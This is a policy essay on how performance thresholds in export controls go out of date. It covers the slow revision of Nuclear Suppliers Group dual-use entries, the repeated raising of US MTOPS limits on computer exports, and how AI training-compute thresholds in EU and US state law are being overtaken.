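Commercial progress can also give members a reason to state that an entry covers a new instrument. A note in the 2019 text names photonic Doppler velocimeters, which use laser light to measure how fast a surface moves in an explosive experiment. Researchers at an American weapons laboratory developed them in the 2000s, largely from parts made for fibre-optic telephone networks. Members added the note without changing the entry's performance limits.

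### How far commercial progress eroded the list

The claim that commercial progress eroded the list can only apply to entries that existed in 1992. The table has 13 of these, and machine tools, frequency changers and carbon fibre bring the total to 16. Oscilloscopes and frequency changers clearly support the claim. Machine tools partly support it, because good commercial machines have reached the accuracy limit but average ones have not. The other 12 entries in the table do not support it, and neither does carbon fibre, because standard fibre was probably already above the stiffness limit when the list took effect.

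These counts probably understate the erosion. Changing a limit takes consensus, so a number can stay the same long after products have passed it. A table row for the frequency limit would show 600 hertz at the bottom of the range in both years, even though manufacturers had redesigned their products around it. The same could be true of some entries that seem unaffected, but only a study of each market, with yearly sales and product data, could confirm this. The 15 entries are also not a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

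The three entries removed by 2019 support the same conclusion as the table. One covered oscilloscopes, and the other two covered equipment for making heavy water. Members dropped the entry for water-hydrogen sulphide columns because a wider trigger-list entry had made it unnecessary, and commercial progress is unlikely to explain why they dropped the one for ammonia converters.

Both clear cases of erosion are in electronics, where faster semiconductors can multiply performance within a few years. Most of the list covers metals and heavy equipment such as furnaces and presses, which improve far more slowly.

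## Agreeing a revision and bringing it into national law

When ordinary products reach a limit on the dual-use list, the limit stays in force until a government proposes a change, the other 47 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) accept it, and each of the 48 amends its own law. The revision lag is the time from when a limit stops fitting to when a corrected limit takes legal effect. It consists of noticing the problem, agreeing a change and legislating. Where public documents give dates, noticing and agreeing together took from under five years to about ten. Legislating usually took another one to two and a half years, but one American change took six.

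### From a proposal to a decision

The group has no technical staff of its own, so in practice a revision starts when a member government decides that an entry is wrong, perhaps after hearing from manufacturers, its licensing officers or a weapons laboratory. The government takes the matter to the Consultative Group, which works between the yearly plenary meetings. There, diplomats based in Vienna and officials from national capitals meet at least twice a year, in April and November, according to Reitmann's (2025) brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

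The Consultative Group can refer technical questions to the Technical Experts Group, whose members are nuclear scientists and practitioners from the member governments. The experts mostly draft entries for new equipment and materials, but they also discuss removing goods that have become too widely available to control. Some governments send their Vienna diplomats instead of experts, and some don't take part regularly, so a few governments with large nuclear industries or weapons laboratories probably do most of the technical work.

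Reitmann describes the experts as monitoring developments in nuclear technology, but the group's own account, which the IAEA published in May 2026, gives them less initiative. They are to keep the lists complete and up to date, but they meet as needed and advise on questions the Consultative Group refers to them. The Consultative Group "may consider" asking whether any technical parameters have become obsolete. The account includes no timetable for checking every entry, so an entry that no government asks about can go unexamined for years.

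The plenary, held in July in recent years, makes the final decision by consensus. A proposal that a government raises in November could win support in April and pass in July, about eight months later. If the experts need more time, or one government wants to consult its industry first, the proposal has to wait for the next plenary, so each delay tends to add a year.

The group's meetings are confidential, which it defends as a way to allow frank discussion and make consensus easier. Outsiders can date a decision from the published text, but they can rarely find out when a government first proposed it or who delayed it. For most entries, they can therefore measure only the total time taken to notice that a limit needed revising and to agree the revision.

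After each yearly plenary, the group publishes the agreed changes on its website. Every three years it sends a consolidated text to the IAEA for official publication. According to the group's presentation of May 2026, each government decides whether to act on the yearly website notice or wait for the IAEA's text. A government that waited for the latest IAEA text, dated April 2026, received the 2023 changes 33 months after members agreed them and the 2025 changes after nine months.

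### The review of 2010–2013

The Technical Experts Group is fairly new. Members revised entries before it existed, and dropped oscilloscopes in 1997, for example. In 2010, at their plenary in Christchurch, they decided to review both lists in full. Technical experts met regularly for three years as the Dedicated Meeting of Technical Experts. Members completed the review at the 2013 plenary in Prague with 54 agreed amendments, including the rewritten entry for frequency changers.

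At the same plenary, they set up the Technical Experts Group as a standing body. The group's account gives no reason, but the size of the review suggests one. So many amendments at once point to a backlog, and a new one starts to build as soon as a one-off review ends. A permanent group can deal with entries one by one and correct what the review missed. Such corrections were soon needed, but the members took nine years to begin them.

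### Ten years for a composite tube

During the review, members raised the trigger list's maximum rotor diameter from 400 to 650 millimetres. At least four entries on the dual-use list had the same 400-millimetre maximum because they covered equipment or parts for making rotors. Members also changed the entry for filament winding machines but left three others at 400 millimetres: mandrels for flow-forming machines, tools for forming bellows, and composite tubes.

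As a result, the entries no longer matched. A workshop that wanted to make a carbon-fibre rotor 500 millimetres across needed a licence for the winding machine, but under the dual-use list it could import a finished tube of that size without a licence. A tube made specially for a centrifuge would still have been on the trigger list, but Iraq's purchases had shown that a buyer can order a part without telling the maker what it is for.

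Members raised the limits for the mandrels and the bellows tools in June 2022, at their plenary in Warsaw. The composite tubes followed in July 2023 in Buenos Aires, about ten years after the end of the review. The group said the change was meant to make the entry consistent with the decisions of 2010–2013 and 2022. It published the new text on its website that month, and the IAEA published it in April 2026, nearly thirteen years after the review.

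At least some members must have known about the mismatch by June 2022, since they corrected two of the three entries then. On that evidence, members took up to nine years to notice the mismatch and about one more to agree on the tubes. They may have spent the extra year on a second change to the entry, which limited it to tubes with walls no more than 12 millimetres thick. The revision therefore extended the control to larger tubes but released thick-walled ones that had been on the list. Without the wall limit, the higher maximum would have brought in thick-walled industrial tubes that nobody could use as rotors.

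Members had already agreed on 650 millimetres, so the correction needed no market study or new estimate of what a weapons programme requires. A search of the list for "400 mm" would have found the entries to correct. Most likely, nobody made that search in the first nine years, or those who did thought the correction could wait. They may have been right that it wasn't urgent, since a new programme would be unlikely to begin with a rotor several times as wide as that of Iran's IR-1. But if a correction this simple took ten years, a disputed one could easily take longer.

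The turboexpander entry may have taken longer still to correct. The list controls these gas-cooling machines if they suit heavy-water plants. In 2025 members reduced the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match the machines' operating temperatures, and added helium to the gases it covers. Turboexpanders were already on the list of March 2000, so the correction took 25 years if the temperature range had been wrong since then.

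The change also came two years after members revised the temperatures and pressures for hydrogen distillation columns, so they had again revised neighbouring entries in different years. The work on the columns may have drawn attention to the turboexpanders.

### Bringing the text into law

The next table gives the time governments took to bring several changes into law, counted from the plenary that agreed them.

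| Change | Agreed | In national or EU law | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency changers rewritten | June 2012 | United States, August 2014 | 26 |
| Frequency changers rewritten | June 2012 | European Union, December 2014 | 30 |
| Water-hydrogen sulphide columns removed | June 2017 | United States, August 2023 | 74 |
| Tritium equipment wording clarified | June 2019 | United States, August 2023 | 50 |
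| Mandrels and bellows tools raised to 650 mm | June 2022 | United States, August 2023 | 14 |
| Changes made in 2024 | July 2024 | European Union, November 2025 | 16 |

Three of these rows come from a single American rule, in which the Commerce Department combined changes from two plenaries held three years apart. The Federal Register (2023) published it on 18 August 2023. The longest delay was for the columns, which members decided to remove from the dual-use list in June 2017. The group did not delete the entry until 2019, and the department took another four years to follow.

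This delay did little harm, since the trigger list still covered the columns. The clarification of the tritium entry mattered more to exporters, because the old wording could be misread as covering every purification system that uses metal hydrides, when members meant only systems for purifying hydrogen isotopes. For more than four years after the group corrected the text, a cautious American company could have applied for a licence it did not need.

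American law exempts export-control rules of this kind from advance notice and public comment, so public consultation did not cause these delays. The 2023 rule took effect on the day it was published and changed only five entries. Officials had to draft the text and clear it with other agencies, but that alone should not take four years. They probably gave small corrections a low priority. The department can move faster, as it did with the 2022 changes.

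Another American agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the results of the 2010–2013 review fairly quickly. The IAEA published the revised trigger list on 13 November 2013, and in August 2014 a rule took effect that brought American controls on nuclear equipment into line with the group's guidelines (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014).

An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2002), took effect on 29 August 2002, 29 months after the March 2000 IAEA text it refers to. This interval is harder to interpret because much of the rule changes the layout and wording of existing American entries to match the international list more closely. The United States had applied most of these controls for years, so the 29 months are partly the time it took to update how they were written.

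The rule also shows why officials may prefer to make changes in batches. Each revision, however small, makes companies reclassify products and check orders in progress. The bureau renumbered some entries to match the European Union's list, which it expected to reduce paperwork and accidental breaches. It also withdrew a licence exemption for small shipments of certain goods, but exporters could still use the exemption until 30 September for cargo already at the docks or on its way to port.

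South Africa adopts the international text as a schedule to its own law. In April 2002, the Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002) reproduced the whole March 2000 list, 25 months after that list was published, and repealed a notice from October 1994. The older notice probably followed the 1992 list. If so, South African exporters may have needed permits for oscilloscopes until 2002, more than four years after the group had removed them from its list.

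Copying a whole document is simple and avoids drafting errors, but the law then refers to one dated edition. A more recent South African notice, acts.co.za's *Declaration of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software and Related Technology*, names the edition of 29 July 2022. That edition has the new limit for mandrels but the old one for composite tubes. A government that follows only the IAEA's editions could not have adopted the new tube limit before April 2026.

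The European Union updates its list every year to reflect the decisions of all the export-control groups. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the 2024 changes. The Commission adopted it on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November, after the two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. European exporters were working under the NSG's 2024 text five months before the IAEA published it. A yearly routine is not especially fast, but it prevents delays like the 74 months in the United States, because officials don't have to decide whether a small correction is worth its own rule.

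### When members are in conflict

Because the group decides by consensus, if 47 governments want to change a limit and one does not, the old limit stays, whether it covers too much or too little. No government can be bound by a limit it rejected, which helps to explain why rival suppliers accept common rules. But any member can withhold its agreement for reasons that have nothing to do with the entry.

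Since 2022 this has been a serious problem for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia and Ukraine both belong to it, to the NSG and to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely affected all three. Russia's objections were not entirely new, since the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia has occasionally obstructed updates to the Wassenaar lists.

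In 2025 Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states, and the European Union, responded by imposing their own controls on the items. Wassenaar members still made small updates to the list that year. The Arrangement also revised its compliance advice for companies, and its experts stayed in contact with the NSG about control lists.

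The European Union needed a legal route around the veto, because the Commission updates the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The arrangement as a whole had not agreed to control these items, which included quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. The Commission treated the member states' own commitments as sufficient and added the items in the same regulation as the ordinary yearly changes.

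Britain can do something similar. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes a national dual-use list, separate from the one that follows the international groups. National lists let governments act without waiting for Russia, but their coverage can differ between countries. A buyer may then find a supplier in a country that has not adopted the new control, while companies in the stricter countries lose the sale.

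Reitmann points out that many countries outside these groups copy the European Union's list into their own law because it combines the lists of all the main groups. When the Union adds an item that Wassenaar's members could not agree on, the control may therefore spread well beyond Europe, even though most of the countries that copy the list have no part in writing it.

The NSG shows some of the same strain but has kept revising its lists. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that its members failed to agree on a public statement at the 2022 and 2023 plenaries. At those meetings, members still changed the diameters for mandrels, bellows tools and composite tubes. More changes followed in 2024 and 2025. The technical work has also continued despite members' failure for years to agree on admitting India.

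One reason may be that Russia, a major exporter of nuclear reactors and fuel, has its own interest in keeping other states from building nuclear weapons. It has less reason to help its opponents restrict chipmaking equipment that its own industry may want. The NSG's recent dual-use changes were also small, and a new diameter for centrifuge tubes has almost no effect on Russia's interests.

This doesn't prove that the NSG has avoided deadlock, because its meetings are confidential. A government could have blocked a larger revision without the public hearing of it, or others could have held back a proposal they expected Russia to reject. In either case, the public record would show much the same run of small, uncontroversial amendments. Outsiders can conclude only that members in open conflict can still agree on technical corrections.

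The conflict may make it harder for members to notice when the list needs revising, even more than it makes it harder to agree on a revision. Members are supposed to tell one another about the exports they refuse and about attempts to evade the controls. Officials who learn that several governments have refused to export the same unlisted kind of pump, for example, have a reason to propose an entry for it. Reitmann writes that members now share less of this information because they are reluctant to give sensitive material to governments they regard as rivals. Some researchers and former officials, mostly American, have proposed a new export-control group to overcome the political deadlock. If that group excluded Russia, its members might share more information, but its list would not bind one of the largest nuclear suppliers.

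### The case for slow revision

Some of the delay has benefits. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) report in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that NSG members argue their common conditions make trade easier by making it predictable for suppliers and customers. A company that spends several years designing a machine wants to know whether the machine will need an export licence when it goes on sale. Makers of frequency changers could cap their standard drives at 599 hertz because they expected the limit to stay at 600. If members had moved the limit every year, manufacturers would have had to keep changing their software or apply for licences for all their drives.

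Stable rules also help the group politically. Developing countries have long complained that export controls deny them technology for peaceful uses, and China, though an NSG member itself, has taken up the complaint in three UN General Assembly resolutions since 2021. Members can reply that they all accept the same published rules, but that reply would be less convincing if a few governments could rewrite the limits quickly.

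Outdated limits usually seem to be a problem for particular industries rather than for exports as a whole. Reitmann cites European Union figures for 2022, when export controls covered 2% of the Union's exports and governments refused 0.04%. These figures combine all dual-use controls, so they are weak evidence about any one entry. They also leave out the cost of products that manufacturers redesigned to avoid a licence.

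Equal treatment of exporters is a good reason to take time over agreeing a revision, but not over legislating for it. Japanese and American manufacturers work to the same international limit until members agree a new one. After that, their limits differ if one government adopts the change within a year and the other waits for the IAEA's next edition. By letting governments choose when to adopt a revision, the group therefore weakens the "level playing field" that it describes as a benefit of common lists. A shared starting date, perhaps twelve months after each plenary, would give exporters time to prepare and treat them more equally. The group could not enforce the date, because governments would still have to pass their own laws, but it could publish the names of those that missed it.

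Catch-all controls provide some cover while a revision is under way. A government that suspected a buyer of planning a centrifuge plant could have blocked the export of a 500-millimetre carbon-fibre tube at any time between 2013 and 2023, even though the tube was not on the dual-use list. A slow revision is therefore less dangerous when a limit misses something, provided that somebody has grounds for suspicion. Catch-all controls do not help when a limit covers too much, because an exporter of an ordinary product that is still on the list needs a licence however innocent the buyer is.

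Delay matters more for products that improve quickly. Suppose members set a limit exactly at the performance of ordinary products, and the law takes effect 26 months later, as it did for frequency changers in the United States. If ordinary products improve by 2% a year, they will be about 4% above the limit by then. They will be 23% above it if they improve by 10% a year, and at almost two and a half times the limit if they improve by 50%. Members could allow for this by setting the limit higher from the start, but they would then leave some better-than-ordinary products uncontrolled until the market caught up.

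## Raising the limit repeatedly: US computer exports from the 1990s to 2006

Computers improved so quickly that the United States raised its performance limit for exporting them seven times between 1994 and 2002, to nearly a thousand times the original value. Officials wanted to keep the fastest machines from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines.

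### How to calculate MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate supercomputer exports, and for some years they used a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a single limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

An engineer could work out a computer's MTOPS rating from its specifications, without running a program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the method. For each part of the computer that did arithmetic or logic, the engineer found the maximum number of operations it could perform per second and multiplied that rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w was the length in bits of the numbers the part handled. Operations on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full, and those on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds.

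The last step combines the parts:

rating = T₁ + C₂ × T₂ + C₃ × T₃ + …

T₁ is the adjusted rate of the fastest part, which counts in full. Each of the other parts counts for 75% of its adjusted rate if the parts share memory. If they don't, the percentage falls in steps to 30% for every part after the 256th, and slow connections can reduce it further.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, collected ratings from chip manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives a rating of 1,283 MTOPS for a server with one 550-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon processor. Each extra processor adds about 1,100, so a server with eight has a rating of 8,983.

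### From 195 to 190,000

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes most of the changes. From 1996, the limits in this table applied to about 50 countries of concern, known as tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Until 2000, the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

| Agreed or announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Computers of the time (MTOPS) |
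|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Desktop with an Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Some workstations already above 195 in 1993 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Large multiprocessor servers: 4,000–5,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Fast Pentium III desktop: 1,710; eight-processor server: 8,983 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Eight-processor server due in mid-2000: 12,251 |
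| August 2000 | 28,000 | Intel desktop chip due in late 2000: 2,667 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | One Intel Itanium server chip: 6,500 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktops in 2004: 6,000–12,000 |

The limit rose by an average of about 91% a year, at least as fast as ordinary computers improved. In 1991 it equalled the combined performance of 32 desktops with a 386 chip, already an old design. In 2004 it equalled that of between 16 and 32 new desktops. But officials left the limit unchanged for three and a half years after January 1996, then raised it five times in the next two and a half. In July 1999, even the new civilian limit equalled only seven fast Pentium III desktops.

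An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. Instead, officials came to rely on manufacturers' product plans. Intel expected its four- and eight-processor servers to reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000, and the government chose limits of 6,500 and 12,300. In the lifetime model's terms, the government set L just above where C would be a year later, so the new limits could not last much longer than a year.

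### A floor and a ceiling

The government had paid for a more careful method in 1995. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart reasoned in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that a limit makes sense only if important military work needs powerful computers, countries of concern can do that work, and suppliers can keep the computers from them. They used these premises to look for a range of workable limits.

The floor of the range was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could not effectively control. Traditional supercomputers were easier to control because they needed special cooling and regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers, who would notice if somebody moved the machine or put it to a new use. But a customer could buy a two-processor Silicon Graphics server for $128,000 and later expand it to as many as 18 processors without the manufacturer's help. Dealers sold thousands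 of these servers. Goodman and colleagues treated a model as uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once a second-hand market had developed, and so put the floor at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

To find the ceiling, they asked people in American military programmes what was the least powerful computer that could do their work. Engineers rarely think in these terms because they usually want a faster machine than the one they have. A group of research applications needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit above those levels would allow the export of computers capable of this work.

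In 1995 the gap between the floor and the ceiling still ran from roughly 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, but it was closing. The researchers expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000. The ceiling would not necessarily rise with it, because although new applications might need more computing power, the minimum for an existing one tends to fall as programmers find better methods. The researchers suspected that by the end of the decade most military applications would run on computers whose export could not be controlled, and they recommended a review at least every 12 months.

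Their floor and ceiling correspond to C and R, but the floor also depends on how companies sell their products. This improves on the simple model, although it makes the floor partly a matter of judgement. The researchers had only about three months, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised them for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable.

The government adopted 7,000 MTOPS, the lower ceiling, as its limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. Its limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS, well below the floor, so it covered computers that the researchers thought nobody could keep track of. Exporters were supposed to work out which of their customers were military.

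### Congress slows the increases

This arrangement soon failed. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, in 1997 exporters sent several computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. In November that year Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level only after justifying the change to Congress and then waiting six months.

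When President Clinton announced the increases of July 1999, the civilian limit rose at once, but the wait kept the notification level and the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS until early 2000. By October 1999, desktop chips had passed that level. GAO listed AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's 400-megahertz G4 at 2,469, and Motorola expected a 4,630-MTOPS version of the G4 by July 2000. Apple sold the G4 in a desktop computer, the Power Mac, and promoted its export-control status with a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. For a few months, a company that wanted to send an ordinary office computer with such a chip to China had to notify the government, just as it would for a supercomputer. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

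The law also required the president to explain which foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly decontrolled computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found the explanations inadequate. In 1999 the administration justified its new limits by arguing that four- and eight-processor computers were too widely available to control, but it did not define "widely available" or "controllability". The Defense Department expected manufacturers to produce millions of these computers, but an industry study it had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 with four processors and fewer than 200,000 with eight.

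The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had even weaker support. The administration predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Demand in the countries of concern was also small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. The auditors also learned that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

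These criticisms show that the administration had poor evidence for its timing, but not that the old limit was still useful, because by then a buyer could get the same computing power another way.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limit applied to each computer separately, but a buyer could connect many computers into a cluster and divide a job among them. Sixteen of the faster desktops of 2004, at 12,000 MTOPS each, had a combined theoretical speed of 192,000 MTOPS. That was above the limit for a single machine, yet none of them needed an individual licence for China.

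A cluster was often slower than the combined performance of its computers suggested. In 1995, ordinary networks carried data between computers 10 to 100 times more slowly than the connections inside a large machine. Clusters therefore did well on jobs that split into nearly independent pieces, such as analysing a set of images, but badly on jobs like weather prediction, where each part of the calculation repeatedly needs results from its neighbours. Because of this weakness, Goodman and colleagues left clusters out of the floor, even though they accepted that governments could not control them.

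Networks and software improved, and in December 2000 GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because they could not prevent clustering. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters could replace controlled computers for the vast majority of applications, and noted that American weapons laboratories were moving to them. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that clusters still did not match the overall performance of single machines, and GAO noted that they were harder to operate. The two positions differ mainly over how much this inconvenience matters, and a weapons laboratory with good programmers and no deadline could tolerate a lot of it.

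Raising the limit could not solve this problem. If officials had instead lowered it enough to make a large cluster hard to assemble, they would have had to license office computers. They could have counted the computers each buyer received, but only by tracking millions of sales through dealers.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

By the early 2000s, government and industry regarded MTOPS as a poor measure. Cheap processors had gained instructions for sound and video that work on short numbers, and counting these instructions overstated the processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. Officials had trouble replacing MTOPS because Congress had written it into the 1997 law.

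In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to use Adjusted Peak Performance instead, and the United States put it into effect in April 2006. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. To rate a computer, an engineer multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, a type built to apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, or by 0.3 if it is not, then adds the results. The total, in trillions of operations per second, is the computer's rating in weighted teraflops (WT).

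The new limit was 0.75 WT. Because the scale gave vector processors more weight, a computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations a second without a licence, but one with vector processors only 0.83 trillion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the weights roughly reflected how the two types performed on real problems. They also helped the bureau control special-order supercomputers while releasing machines built from mass-produced chips from control. Officials changed scales because MTOPS had become a poor way to separate the computers worth controlling from those that could no longer be controlled, and the new scale separated them more clearly.

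Under the new measure, a chip that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has a rating of zero, however fast it is with shorter ones. Most AI training uses shorter numbers, so the rating is a poor guide to a chip's value for that work.

The change also did not bring clusters under control. Under the instructions, exporters do not add up processors connected by a local area network, so a room full of ordinary servers is rated as separate machines. The Bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers and said it had taken them into account in choosing the limit. However, it kept a rule that bars exporters from using the main licence exemption for parts they know will take a computer over the limit.

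While converting its old limits to the new unit, the Bureau found one that officials had repeatedly overlooked when they raised the others. Since the mid-1990s, computers below 500 MTOPS had been exempt from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales to military and police users in countries that supported terrorism. By 2006 the exemption had no effect, because the controls it referred to no longer covered any computer that slow.

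### What the limits achieved

The controls probably did the most good before the mid-1990s, when supercomputers were few and depended on their manufacturers. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which countries of concern had secretly obtained and used Western supercomputers during the Cold War. But the controls also encouraged rivals. Indian researchers, frustrated by high prices and export conditions, built their own machine, the 64-processor Param 8600 of 1992, from commercially available chips. By the mid-1990s more than 30 Param computers were in use, some in Canada and western Europe.

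Later the controls were more useful for recovering computers than for stopping their export. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute returned an American computer that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence. Russia agreed, after two years of negotiations, to move 16 IBM computers from a nuclear weapons laboratory to a commercial centre. In both cases the licence requirement gave the US government grounds to complain. The government was less successful at finding such cases, and by 2002 it had more than 700 overdue inspections in China.

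Licensing figures are weak evidence of how many harmful sales the government prevented. Between November 1997 and August 1999, it approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, and GAO estimated that 141 of them may have been going to sensitive users. Both figures cover only approved exports. The Defense Department had not completed the yearly security assessments that Congress required, so nobody had measured what the exports contributed to foreign weapons programmes.

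In 2001 the US Energy Department judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, but the export limit was already 85,000. The State Department replied that a slower computer would mainly make the designers wait, since weapons design doesn't need instant answers. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that simulating a nuclear explosion also relies on data from real tests, which few countries have, and that the first bombs were designed with slide rules. A limit on computers could therefore delay an experienced weapons state a little, while a new one faced more serious obstacles than a lack of computing power.

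By 2006, the limit placed a fairly small burden on exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected that year's change to cut licence applications for these computers by 90%, which meant only six fewer applications in six months.

One American limit never needed raising because it was meant to restrict nearly all computers. The government required a licence to export any computer of 6 MTOPS or more, about the level of a 386, to Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. As commercial computers became faster, the limit covered a larger share of them. In 2006 the government converted it to the new unit and kept it almost unchanged.

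## How AI compute thresholds are overtaken

The American export limits applied to a computer's speed, but AI laws count the total operations used to train a model, regardless of which computers do the work or how long they take. A developer therefore can't avoid a threshold by linking many small machines, as buyers of computers could. But AI thresholds share another weakness of the old limits, which is that programmers keep finding ways to do the same job with less computing. Goodman and colleagues noticed this in 1995, and in AI it happens very fast.

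### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest of the main thresholds. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP, as did two US federal rules that are no longer in effect.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Applies since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce its risks; secure it; report serious incidents |
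| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Applies since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report on the model; report critical safety incidents to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about training plans and safety tests |
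| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | Get a licence to export the finished model's parameters, if they are not public |

Both state laws add duties for large companies. New York defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California uses the same revenue test. New York requires these developers to register with the state and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), fines there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law, which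 starts to apply in 2027.

A developer that passes any of the three thresholds now in law has to test, publish and report, but it doesn't need permission to train or sell its model. The Diffusion Framework was closer to the export controls of the dual-use list, since it would have used a number to decide when a government licence was required. The Commerce Department abandoned it days before companies were due to comply.

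The European threshold is also less rigid than the American ones. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model capable enough.

### Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets

If an AI chip does 400 trillion useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many more companies can afford.

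These costs fall as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. At that rate, the cost of a training run of fixed size halves every 2.6 years and takes almost nine years to fall to a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows much faster, about fivefold a year. Cheaper operations account for a factor of only 1.3, and the remaining factor of almost four comes mainly from developers using more chips for longer. So companies pass a fixed compute threshold mostly by spending more.

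One kind of hardware progress may be faster than the 1.3 figure. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and developers have found that they can do much of the training with such numbers. Under the AI thresholds, unlike the old MTOPS formula, every operation counts once, whatever the length of the numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips ran twice as fast. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach 10^26 operations for much less money, although each operation is less precise.

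When European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models had passed it. By June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Growth from 30 to 165 in three and a half years would average about 63% a year, and the forecast is for more new models each year than the last. According to the paper, this growth could burden many developers and strain governments' capacity to monitor and enforce the rules.

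The forecast dates from April 2025 and depends on continued growth in training compute. If developers rely more on better methods and stop enlarging their training runs, fewer models will exceed either threshold. Regulation wouldn't be any easier, because models below the threshold could be as capable as those the forecast expected above it.

It is harder to say how many of these models would pose little risk and so count as over-inclusion. Standard carbon fibre that exceeds the stiffness limit today is about as stiff as it was in 1992, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Many developers will have such models, which will be ordinary compared with the best of their time, but this won't make the models harmless.

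### Better algorithms and the 15-month sum

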